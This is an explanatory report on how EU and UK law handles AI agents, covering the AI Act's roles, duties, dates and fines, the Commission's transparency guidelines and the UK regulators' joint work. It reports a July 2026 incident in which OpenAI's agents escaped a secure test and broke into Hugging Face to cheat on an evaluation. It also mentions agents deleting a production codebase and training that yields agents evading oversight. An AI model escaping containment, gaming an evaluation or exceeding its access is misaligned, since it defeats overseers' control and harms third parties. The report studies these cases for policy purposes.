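# How Governments Regulate AI Agents, and Whether Their Rules Are Converging

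## What AI agents are and why they are hard to regulate

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools, with limited human involvement along the way. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a paper from the Centre for Responsible AI in Chennai, reports that businesses already use agents to write code, make financial transactions and manage supply chains. Regulators often use "agentic AI" to mean the same thing, though some reserve that term for several agents working together.

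Governments have so far regulated agents mostly through laws that have no separate category for them, including the EU's AI Act of 2024, data protection and consumer law, and bank supervision rules. More recently, some have added guidance specific to agents. A company that offers one agent in several countries faces several sets of rules, and the more similar they are, the less compliance work it has to repeat.

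### An order for a boiler part

Suppose a household's boiler has stopped because its fan has failed. The home-repair company that covers the boiler offers an agent in its app. The householder types in the boiler's model number and asks the agent to find a replacement fan, have it delivered by Friday and spend no more than £150.

An AI agent is built around a general-purpose AI model, here a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model can describe how to buy a fan but cannot buy one. To act, it needs additional software, which *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a comparison of legal definitions by two postgraduate researchers in London and Paris, describes as a loop. The software prompts the model, reads the model's output as an instruction to some tool, runs the instruction, feeds the result back into the model's input, and repeats until it meets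 a stopping condition. For the boiler, one pass might search the web, another might check the part number against the manufacturer's manual, and the last might make the payment.

The agent's tools determine what it can attempt, and its permissions determine what it may do without asking, such as reading the customer's address or charging a stored card up to £150. A permission can include an approval trigger, a preset condition under which the agent must stop and get a person's consent. Without the payment tool, the same model becomes a shopping assistant that gives the householder a link. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, draws a similar distinction in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). It treats a system as an agent if it uses live information in a loop of planning and acting, but not if it only looks the information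 up.

### Who answers for the wrong part

Suppose the fan arrives and does not fit. At least five parties had a hand in the order.

| Party | In this example | What it controls | How it might have caused the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The AI company that trained the general-purpose model | The model's abilities and built-in safeguards | The model misreads a part number |
| Provider | The software firm that built the agent and sells it under its own name | The loop, the standing instructions, the choice of tools | The agent skips the check against the manual |
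| Deployer | The home-repair company | Spending limits, approval triggers, which customers get access | It sets no approval trigger for goods that the buyer cannot return |
| Tool or platform operator | The online marketplace, the payment service | Listings, access, transaction records | The listing names the wrong boiler |
| User | The householder | The goal and the details | The householder mistypes the model number |

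Causes can combine, and different firms hold the records needed to separate them. One company can also hold two roles. If the home-repair company built the agent itself, it would be both provider and deployer, and the EU AI Act assigns different duties to each role.

Osmond and Jego think that this pair of roles doesn't work for agents. Their example is a company that downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published), runs it in a loop and gives it write access to a live database. The company has changed what the system can do, and they find no clear rule in the Act for attributing liability. The example only partly supports their claim, because the Act defines a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name as a provider, whoever trained the underlying model. It is harder to decide how to divide liability between that company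 and the model's developer, and Mohanty agrees that no settled framework exists for doing so.

The DRCF regulators are firmer on the narrower point that an organisation using an agent is no less responsible for complying with the law because the agent acts autonomously. Both positions can hold, because the householder may know whom to complain to while the firms behind the app still dispute who bears the cost. Ashurst, a law firm, advises businesses to map their supply chains and agree by contract how to divide that cost.

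### Why rules for advice strain when a system acts

Many AI rules took shape when a system typically produced an answer and a person, acting as the safeguard, decided what to do with it. An agent carries out most steps without that person, which makes regulation harder in several ways.

One difficulty is the number of decisions an agent makes. If each step in the boiler order goes wrong one time in a hundred, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, over 20 steps and 63% over 100. An industry executive whom Mohanty interviewed simply multiplied the probability of error by the number of steps, which is roughly right for short chains but too high for long ones. Real errors are rarely independent, since a misread part number affects every later step, though a check may catch it. Either way, a model that gets 99% of single answers right can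 still be an unreliable buyer. Osmond and Jego raise this kind of objection to the testing recommended by NIST, the US standards institute. In their reading, that testing measures fixed outputs against a known baseline.

Agents' speed also makes them hard to regulate. The DRCF regulators point out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, which makes the process hard for a user to follow. A right to see the terms before buying does little to protect a user who first sees them after the purchase.

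It can also be unclear which of an agent's actions the user authorised. The householder approved a goal and a budget, and the agent decided the rest. Another of Mohanty's interviewees gave the example of telling an agent "I want to throw a party", after which it could infer the guests and the theme, send the invitations and buy the supplies. Some mistakes cannot be undone. Mohanty reports an executive's account of agents that erroneously deleted an entire production codebase. Criminal law has a particular difficulty with agents because its statutes traditionally depend on proof of human intent, as the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

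Long supply chains make these problems worse. The marketplace may use its own sales agent, so two companies' systems make the deal. The DRCF regulators warn that limited transparency in such arrangements, and errors that spread from one agent to the next, can make it hard to establish who is responsible. The model maker, the seller and the buyer may also be in three different countries, and Mohanty lists cross-border disputes as an unresolved issue.

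People disagree about how much new law this requires. The four UK regulators hold that existing regimes cover agents. Ohm said that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may all apply to agents, but still wanted legislation. As things stand, Ohm told the news site Tech Policy Press, there will be "a lot of confusing case law". The DRCF paper, from March 2026, also described most agents then in use as closely supervised and limited to a few steps, but events that summer made this description look outdated.

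### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in to part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. Five days later OpenAI said that the intrusion came from its own models. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the models had left a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation.

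Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. Roughly 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face, he said, though news reports often refer to a single agent.

Policymakers responded to the case quickly. By 23 July, the US House had a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

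The incident provides only limited evidence about everyday agents. It happened inside a developer's own test, with the model's guardrails switched off, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted. There was no deployer or customer. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Act's scope, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The case therefore bears most directly on how developers contain their models, and only indirectly on what a home-repair company should do. The indirect lesson is still serious, because agents given a narrow goal pursued it by means that their operator had not approved.

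### Eleven definitions compared

Before a regulator can require anything of an agent, it has to say which systems it means. Osmond and Jego compared how eleven sources do so, and found all of them inaccurate. The set is more mixed than the phrase "legal frameworks" in their title suggests. It contains:

- the EU AI Act;
- guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions;
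- a European Commission report on the agentic AI landscape;
- the principles of the OECD and the G7;
- NIST's risk management framework;
- early guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office;
- Singapore's general AI framework of 2020;
- guidance from New Zealand;
- guidance from New South Wales;
- an academic working paper;
- a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

Only the AI Act is binding legislation. The two researchers used technical documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft, as their standard of comparison.

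Osmond and Jego sort the inaccuracies into four kinds. The most common is describing software in terms of human faculties, as when the Commission's report credits agents with "judgment calls". Another is treating the number of agents as the defining feature, as the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Commission both do when they reserve "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents. A third is describing autonomy in terms of varying "levels", as the AI Act, NIST and the OECD do, whereas Osmond and Jego see a change of structure, from a single output to a loop with tools. The fourth is describing agents as continuously learning, as New South Wales does, although a typical deployed agent runs on a model whose parameters no longer change. Its "memory" is stored text that the software feeds back into the model.

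These mistakes can have legal consequences. The boiler agent, a single model in a loop with a payment tool, fits New Zealand's description of agentic AI but not the Commission's. A duty to recertify any system that "learns" would apply even when the model had not changed, and would not cover the developer's decision about which customer data to store. Osmond and Jego argue that rules aimed at a model's supposed judgement cover systems that pose no special risk and leave out the engineering choices that create risk, such as tool permissions, access controls and standing instructions.

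The points about counting agents and about memory are the most persuasive, because an inspector could check both. The objection to "levels" is weaker. Somebody still has to decide how much money an agent may spend before a person must approve, and that is a question of degree, even if adding a loop may well be a difference in kind. Osmond and Jego's own definition has an agent "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing", which is close to the vocabulary they criticise. They also maintain that an agent's instructions, permissions and surrounding code strictly bound its behaviour. Less than four months later, OpenAI's agents got past the boundary OpenAI had set. Osmond and Jego could fairly answer that this was a failure of containment and therefore an engineering problem, but a regulator who had read only the permissions on paper would not have expected it.

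Official usage has meanwhile moved in different directions. The OECD's expert group now distinguishes an AI agent from agentic AI, which it says generally means multiple coordinated agents, according to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The DRCF paper draws the same distinction. Osmond and Jego call this usage a categorical error, though it does less harm where the single agent has its own definition. In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for global finance, dropped a draft recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

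Mohanty declines to define agents, arguing that their characteristics change too fast for a static definition, and looks instead at what they do. The law can also do without a definition of agents to some extent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that neither the AI Act nor its draft supporting standards define "agent", yet the Act still covers agents through its general definition of an AI system.

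### Four tests of convergence

Regulators in two countries can use the same words but impose different requirements, or impose the same requirements with very different penalties. Convergence, meaning growing similarity between jurisdictions, therefore has to be judged on four separate tests, and progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the others. Each test also requires a comparison over time, because two laws that use the same old OECD definition are similar but may not be growing more similar.

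**Shared definitions.** Two regimes share a definition if their rules cover the same systems. Common wording is evidence of this, but it would be stronger evidence if regulators in both places treated the boiler agent alike. If one country classed it as "agentic" and another as ordinary software, with different duties as a result, that would be evidence against a shared definition.

**Shared controls** are the things a deployer has to do in practice: limit the agent's access to tools, keep logs, set approval triggers, and be able to stop the agent. Controls count as shared only if the requirements match in enough detail for an engineer to build to them. Two regulators may both call for human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people understand, supervise, interrupt and correct a system. They don't share a control if one requires consent before each large payment and the other accepts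 a monthly review of the logs.

Rules have **similar legal force** when companies face similar consequences for ignoring them. Comparable fines, licence conditions or liability would count as evidence of convergence, while a statute in one country and voluntary guidance in another would count against it. Enforcement decisions and court rulings matter as much as the texts, because courts and supervisors may use voluntary guidance to judge whether a firm behaved reasonably, and a statute that nobody enforces may change very little.

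**Mutual recognition** means that one jurisdiction accepts compliance evidence produced for another. An agreement or a regulator's decision would prove it if, for example, it allowed a test report prepared for Singapore to satisfy an authority in Paris. If a company has to repeat the assessment, that is evidence against mutual recognition, even where the two assessments cover nearly identical questions. International technical standards fall in between, because they let a company reuse its own work but do not oblige any authority to accept it. In the EU, a standard gives a presumption of compliance only after its reference appears in the Official Journal.

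## The EU AI Act applied to agents

The EU AI Act does not define agents, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, holds that the Act's definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" already cover them. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, explains that an agent usually adds some form of interface to its general-purpose model. The whole therefore counts as an AI system, and the rules for both models and systems apply.

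The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover agents. It includes any machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the autonomy clause covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that runs for many steps alone, adaptiveness covers accumulated memory, and influence on an environment covers the use of tools. The paper says lawmakers deliberately chose not to mention agents, since a law that named particular architectures would need constant revision. That explains the wording, though lawmakers can hardly have had today's agents in mind when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

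### Which rules apply to which agent

The Act sorts systems mainly by use, so two agents built on the same model can face very different duties. Suppose the home-repair company starts serving households in France and recruits technicians there with a second agent, which reads CVs, ranks the applicants and drafts the rejection emails. The Act can apply to the company even if it is based outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act covers foreign providers that sell into the EU and foreign deployers whose systems produce output for use there.

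Article 5 bans some practices. For agents, the European Commission singles out the bans on manipulation and on exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Both apply when a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. If a sales agent began frightening elderly customers into buying boiler cover, the company could not defend itself merely by showing that nobody had told the agent to do so. The Commission therefore warns that compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design.

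Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products, is itself such a product, or has an intended use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and law enforcement. The list includes the recruitment agent's use. The boiler agent's use is not listed, and the agent is not a safety component. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, excludes software that serves only user assistance, efficiency or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that adjusted the boiler's burner would need closer examination.

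Some systems in the Annex III areas are exempt from the high-risk class because they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only books interviews might qualify. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and ranking applicants on their work history is almost certainly profiling.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their risk class depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class simply by describing its product's purpose differently. Draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same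 materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

For systems below the high-risk class, Article 50 requires transparency. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people to let them know they are dealing with AI. They must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some published text on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The duty to let people know they are dealing with AI applies to both of the home-repair company's agents.

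The Act requires very little of systems outside these categories. An older European Commission Q&A cites an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. If the home-repair company bought its boiler agent from a software firm, it would have to avoid the banned practices and support its staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the Omnibus has softened. The Act would not require it to cap the agent's spending or set an approval trigger. Consumer protection law would still apply, but it was not written with such controls in mind.

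### Duties on the underlying model

Makers of general-purpose models have their own duties, chiefly to document the model and to inform the companies that build on it. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate models itself, and says that a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that decision.

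A voluntary Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures, and it deals with agents more directly than the Act does. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, signatories test a model as part of a larger system with tools, not only on single, self-contained requests. They must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and must hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable. Under the Act, companies may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised European standards create a presumption of conformity, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code does so too.

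These rules may not apply to a model in the laboratory. The Act exempts research and testing before release, and some lawyers invoke this exemption for OpenAI's July test. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That doesn't obviously describe models that broke out of a closed test. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before their release, so whether the rules apply may depend on which of OpenAI's models took part and whether they were already on the market.

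### What deployers of high-risk agents must do

The main deployer duties are in Articles 26 and 27. They apply only to high-risk systems and do not take effect until December 2027. The table applies Article 26, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, to the recruitment agent.

| Duty under Article 26 | What it could mean for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | If the instructions allow shortlisting only, the agent does not send rejections |
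| Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it | A trained recruiter can overrule a ranking and stop the agent |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls it | The selection criteria fit the vacancy |
| Monitor the system, and if it presents a risk, suspend it and alert the provider or distributor and the authority | Someone checks whether the agent rejects one group of applicants unusually often |
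| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Records survive long enough for a rejected applicant to complain |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace | Staff hear about it first if the agent also ranks internal candidates |
| Tell people that a high-risk system makes decisions about them or assists in making them | The job advertisement mentions the agent |

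How well a deployer can oversee a system depends on what the provider has built. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output, and use a "stop" button or something similar to halt it in a safe state. Stopping a program that scores CVs is simple, but if an agent is stopped after sending 40 of 100 rejection emails and rearranging half the interview calendar, somebody needs to have decided beforehand what a safe state is.

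The Act also leaves open how often a person must step in. Oversight must match the risk, the context and the level of autonomy, but the Act does not generally require a person to approve individual actions. Remote biometric identification is an exception, since two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring approval for certain actions would be a sensible way to comply, but a provider could argue for periodic review instead.

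The Act's log-keeping rule also leaves a gap, because deployers must keep only the logs under their control. Records of a recruitment agent's actions may be spread across a job board, an email service and a calendar that belong to other firms. The deployer's own log could then show that the agent made a request but not what happened next.

If a serious incident occurs, the deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The term covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the recruitment agent could therefore count as a serious incident. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with their own sector's governance rules.

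Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess and price life and health insurance. It does not cover ordinary private employers, so the home-repair company could deploy its recruitment agent without an assessment, while a bank would need one for a lending agent.

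The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, and the specific risks to them. It must also describe the human oversight and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the result to the authority and updates the assessment when any of these elements changes. Assessments of agents may need frequent updates, since a new tool can change both the risks and the people affected. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

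### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Changing the purpose is the easiest to do by accident, because a few lines of instructions can change what a general-purpose agent is used for. If the home-repair company bought a general office agent and set it to rank job applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. It would then need, among other things, a risk management system, technical documentation, a quality management system, a formal conformity assessment and an entry in an EU database.

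Adding a tool to an agent that is already high-risk is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for the change in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Connecting the recruitment agent to a different calendar would probably not qualify, but letting it search applicants' social media might.

A company in this position needs information that only the original provider has. The Omnibus spells out what the provider must supply: enough documentation to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The provider does not have to supply any of this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

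Together with the draft guidelines of May 2026, this gives sellers of general-purpose agents a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in all their documents. The exclusion keeps the product out of the high-risk class, and a customer who ignores it takes on the provider's duties with no right to the provider's help. Large employers can negotiate for that help, but small ones may not realise that they need to.

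The Act also partly addresses Osmond and Jego's example of a company that builds an agent on an open-weight model. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires the system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they give the model away. The developer of a model that anyone can download probably could not sign an agreement with every company that uses it. Such an agreement also would not settle who pays for harm.

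### Consumers and automated decisions

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an activity as professional if it brings a person regular economic benefit. A householder who uses a personal AI agent to find a fan for their own boiler is therefore not a deployer and has no duties under the Act, but a self-employed heating engineer who uses the same agent to buy parts for customers is a deployer.

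The exemption for personal use covers only the user, so the provider of a personal agent keeps all its duties. But an agent used by a consumer may have no deployer at all. Nobody then has to meet the Act's requirements for deployers, which makes the provider's design choices more important.

When an organisation's agent makes decisions about people, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. *AI Agents Under EU Law*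 lists Article 22 among the rules that recruitment agents trigger. The AI Act's high-risk duties are still a year away, so Article 22 is one of the main EU rules that a rejected applicant can use now.

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European data protection authorities have long held that a token human check does not take a decision outside it. A company is therefore unlikely to avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve 200 rejections in a minute. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By the same logic, an agent's ranking of candidates could be the decision if recruiters nearly always follow it, even though a person gives the final approval.

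### Dates and fines

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the AI Act's timetable. EU lawmakers signed it on 8 July 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a briefing by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives its entry into force as 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

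The Commission first proposed tying the start of those rules to the readiness of technical standards and other support, but the adopted text sets fixed dates. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the European leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope, gives them as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The earlier date applies to systems used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

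| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the decision | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| Bans on manipulation and the other original prohibitions | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Model makers | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
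| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Disclosing deepfakes and other Article 50 uses | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Marking synthetic content | Providers | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
| Bans on AI-made sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
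| High-risk rules for Annex III uses | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk rules for AI in products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which it is the lower. A small or medium-sized company with a turnover of €20 million would therefore risk at most €600,000 for a breach of Article 50, while a larger company with a turnover of €200 million would risk up to €15 million. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives 2 February 2027 as the date from which providers' tools for detecting watermarks must work with one another.

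The new bans on sexual imagery can apply to general-purpose agents with image tools. They cover products made to generate the banned images, and also products whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards.

Enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and the national authorities gained their powers, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Systems already on the market when the rules for high-risk systems start will be exempt until someone significantly modifies them. The exemption may not last long for agents, because providers often replace the underlying model.

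### What the transparency guidelines ask of agents

In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* reported that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour while running. The Article 50 guidelines of 20 July 2026 partly fill this gap. They devote a paragraph to agents and discuss them again when covering labels, reminders and content marking.

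Under the guidelines, Article 50 covers an agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with other people while it carries out the task, such as by making a booking, negotiating a contract or buying something. The provider must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider can't predict whom the agent will deal with, as is often the case, the agent should identify itself by default wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. It should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation, including when it relies on another AI system's output.

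Suppose the boiler agent emails a parts dealer to ask whether a fan is in stock. If a person may read the email, it should carry an AI label and name the party the agent is acting for. No label is needed if the agent only exchanges data with the dealer's own sales agent and no person sees the exchange. The provider does not have to mark the agent's web requests or intermediate reasoning as synthetic content, but it would have to mark a comparison of fans written for the householder.

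The European Commission considers one clear notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, but says periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them. Calling the software an "assistant" does not count as notice. Providers also cannot argue that everyone now knows about chatbots and agents, because knowing they exist does not help a person recognise one. The guidelines point to electronic credentials in the EU's digital identity wallets as a way to prove identity and authority.

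The Commission's guidelines go beyond the Act by expecting an agent to disclose whom it represents. Article 50 requires that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not mention the person behind it. The Commission argues that the addition is needed for transparency about delegated authority and accountability, which is reasonable when an agent can conclude contracts. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider whose agent disclosed that it was an AI but not whom it represented would depart from the guidelines without clearly breaking the law.

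The guidelines had also not been formally adopted in July. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that they become applicable only on formal adoption, once all the language versions are ready. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, already addresses agents in its own explanation of Article 50, *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*.

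Outside transparency, the complaint still has merit. The July guidelines were not meant to settle which tools a deployer should withhold from an agent or when a new tool amounts to a substantial modification. For such questions, companies have the Service Desk page. The European Commission has revised it since lawmakers agreed the Omnibus, but the page still describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The AI Office has asked for outside technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security, and may develop further strategies "if need be". On data protection, the European Data Protection Supervisor's description of agentic AI explains the technology but not how companies should apply Article 22 to it.

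### Whether the Act can control the agents it covers

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act covers most agents but argue that it is poorly designed to control them. They say it takes three assumptions from product safety law, namely that a system's boundaries can be defined before sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between the companies involved. These assumptions hold less well for agents, because much of the risk arises only when someone connects a model to particular tools in a particular setting.

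The paper tests the argument on Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, consistent and robust. Accuracy requires a right answer, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is plainly correct. The paper also describes Anthropic's 2025 experiments in which its model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and, in a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, gave away a games console. Those failures are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The housing example is more relevant to them, because a more capable model still faces a choice on which reasonable people disagree.

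The first of their three criticisms of the Act's institutions concerns monitoring. Regulators check a system from time to time, while an agent acts continuously, and the division of powers between national authorities and the AI Office could delay a response. The Omnibus has eased this problem for some agents by putting the AI Office in charge where one company makes both the model and the system. But if the home-repair company's agent ran on another firm's model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. Both regulators would have to deal with a fault in how the agent and the model work together.

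Gardhouse and colleagues also object to the Act's reliance on self-regulation. Industry helps write the standards, and providers have wide discretion in following the code, both of which could weaken the limits on agents. Their remaining concern is that effective supervision requires technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments struggle to provide. This may be the most serious of the three concerns, because better drafting cannot fix it.

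*AI Agents Under EU Law* is more favourable to the Act. It argues that the existing requirements address the risks of agents in principle, but that providers lack a method for applying them. It recommends that a provider start with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Limits on the agent's permissions should sit outside the model, so that separate software blocks a forbidden payment whatever the model's output. The paper warns that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, can produce agents that evade oversight. It concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently comply with the Act.

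Both papers consider agents covered by the Act and find that some fit its requirements badly, but they disagree about what should follow. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that an agent that cannot meet the requirements should stay off the market in high-risk uses until its provider can trace what it does, which is how product safety law is supposed to work. Gardhouse and colleagues think the requirements measure the wrong things, so that an agent could satisfy them and still behave badly, and they want policymakers to change their approach.

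They also disagree about technical standards. *AI Agents Under EU Law* relies on the harmonised standards now in preparation to turn general duties into something engineers can build. But most of the drafts were confidential when it appeared, and the paper acknowledges that it inferred from the Act what they would need to contain, so its case for relying on them is partly a prediction. Its reading of the law is more convincing, since most of the duties are broad enough to apply to agents. Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing about supervision, because a broad duty achieves little unless an authority can detect a breach. Neither view will be properly tested on a high-risk agent before December 2027.

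## The UK's joint approach to personal AI agents

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its governments have preferred to let existing regulators apply existing law to AI, and ministers renewed that policy in February 2026. In DSIT and DBT's joint letter *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the technology and business secretaries asked 19 regulators for plans to support safe AI innovation and for annual progress reports. They also wanted guidance on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI, according to MLex's *UK data, competition, financial watchdogs asked to publish AI guidance* (2026).

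Four regulators lead the work on personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. They coordinate it through the DRCF:

- the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law;
- the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises and supervises financial firms;
- the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), now becoming the Information Commission, enforces data protection law;
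- Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety.

The DRCF has no enforcement powers of its own, so a company that breaks the law has to deal with the member regulator that enforces it, and possibly with several. The DRCF's March 2026 paper gives the example of a retail assistant that could raise concerns for all four members at once, as Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF’s quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out.

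### From discussion paper to warning

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) came out on 9 March, before any of the year's joint documents. It is short, practical and encouraging guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers. The CMA starts from the economic potential of AI and argues that customers who don't trust an agent won't use it. But it is firm that the same consumer rules apply whether a customer deals with a person or with software.

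The DRCF paper followed on 31 March and imposed no requirements on firms. The DRCF described it as a contribution to debate, not an indication of any member's policy. The paper sorts systems into five levels of autonomy, which Ashurst lists as tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. The regulators regarded the last two as largely theoretical at the time. They also presented regulation as a way to enable innovation.

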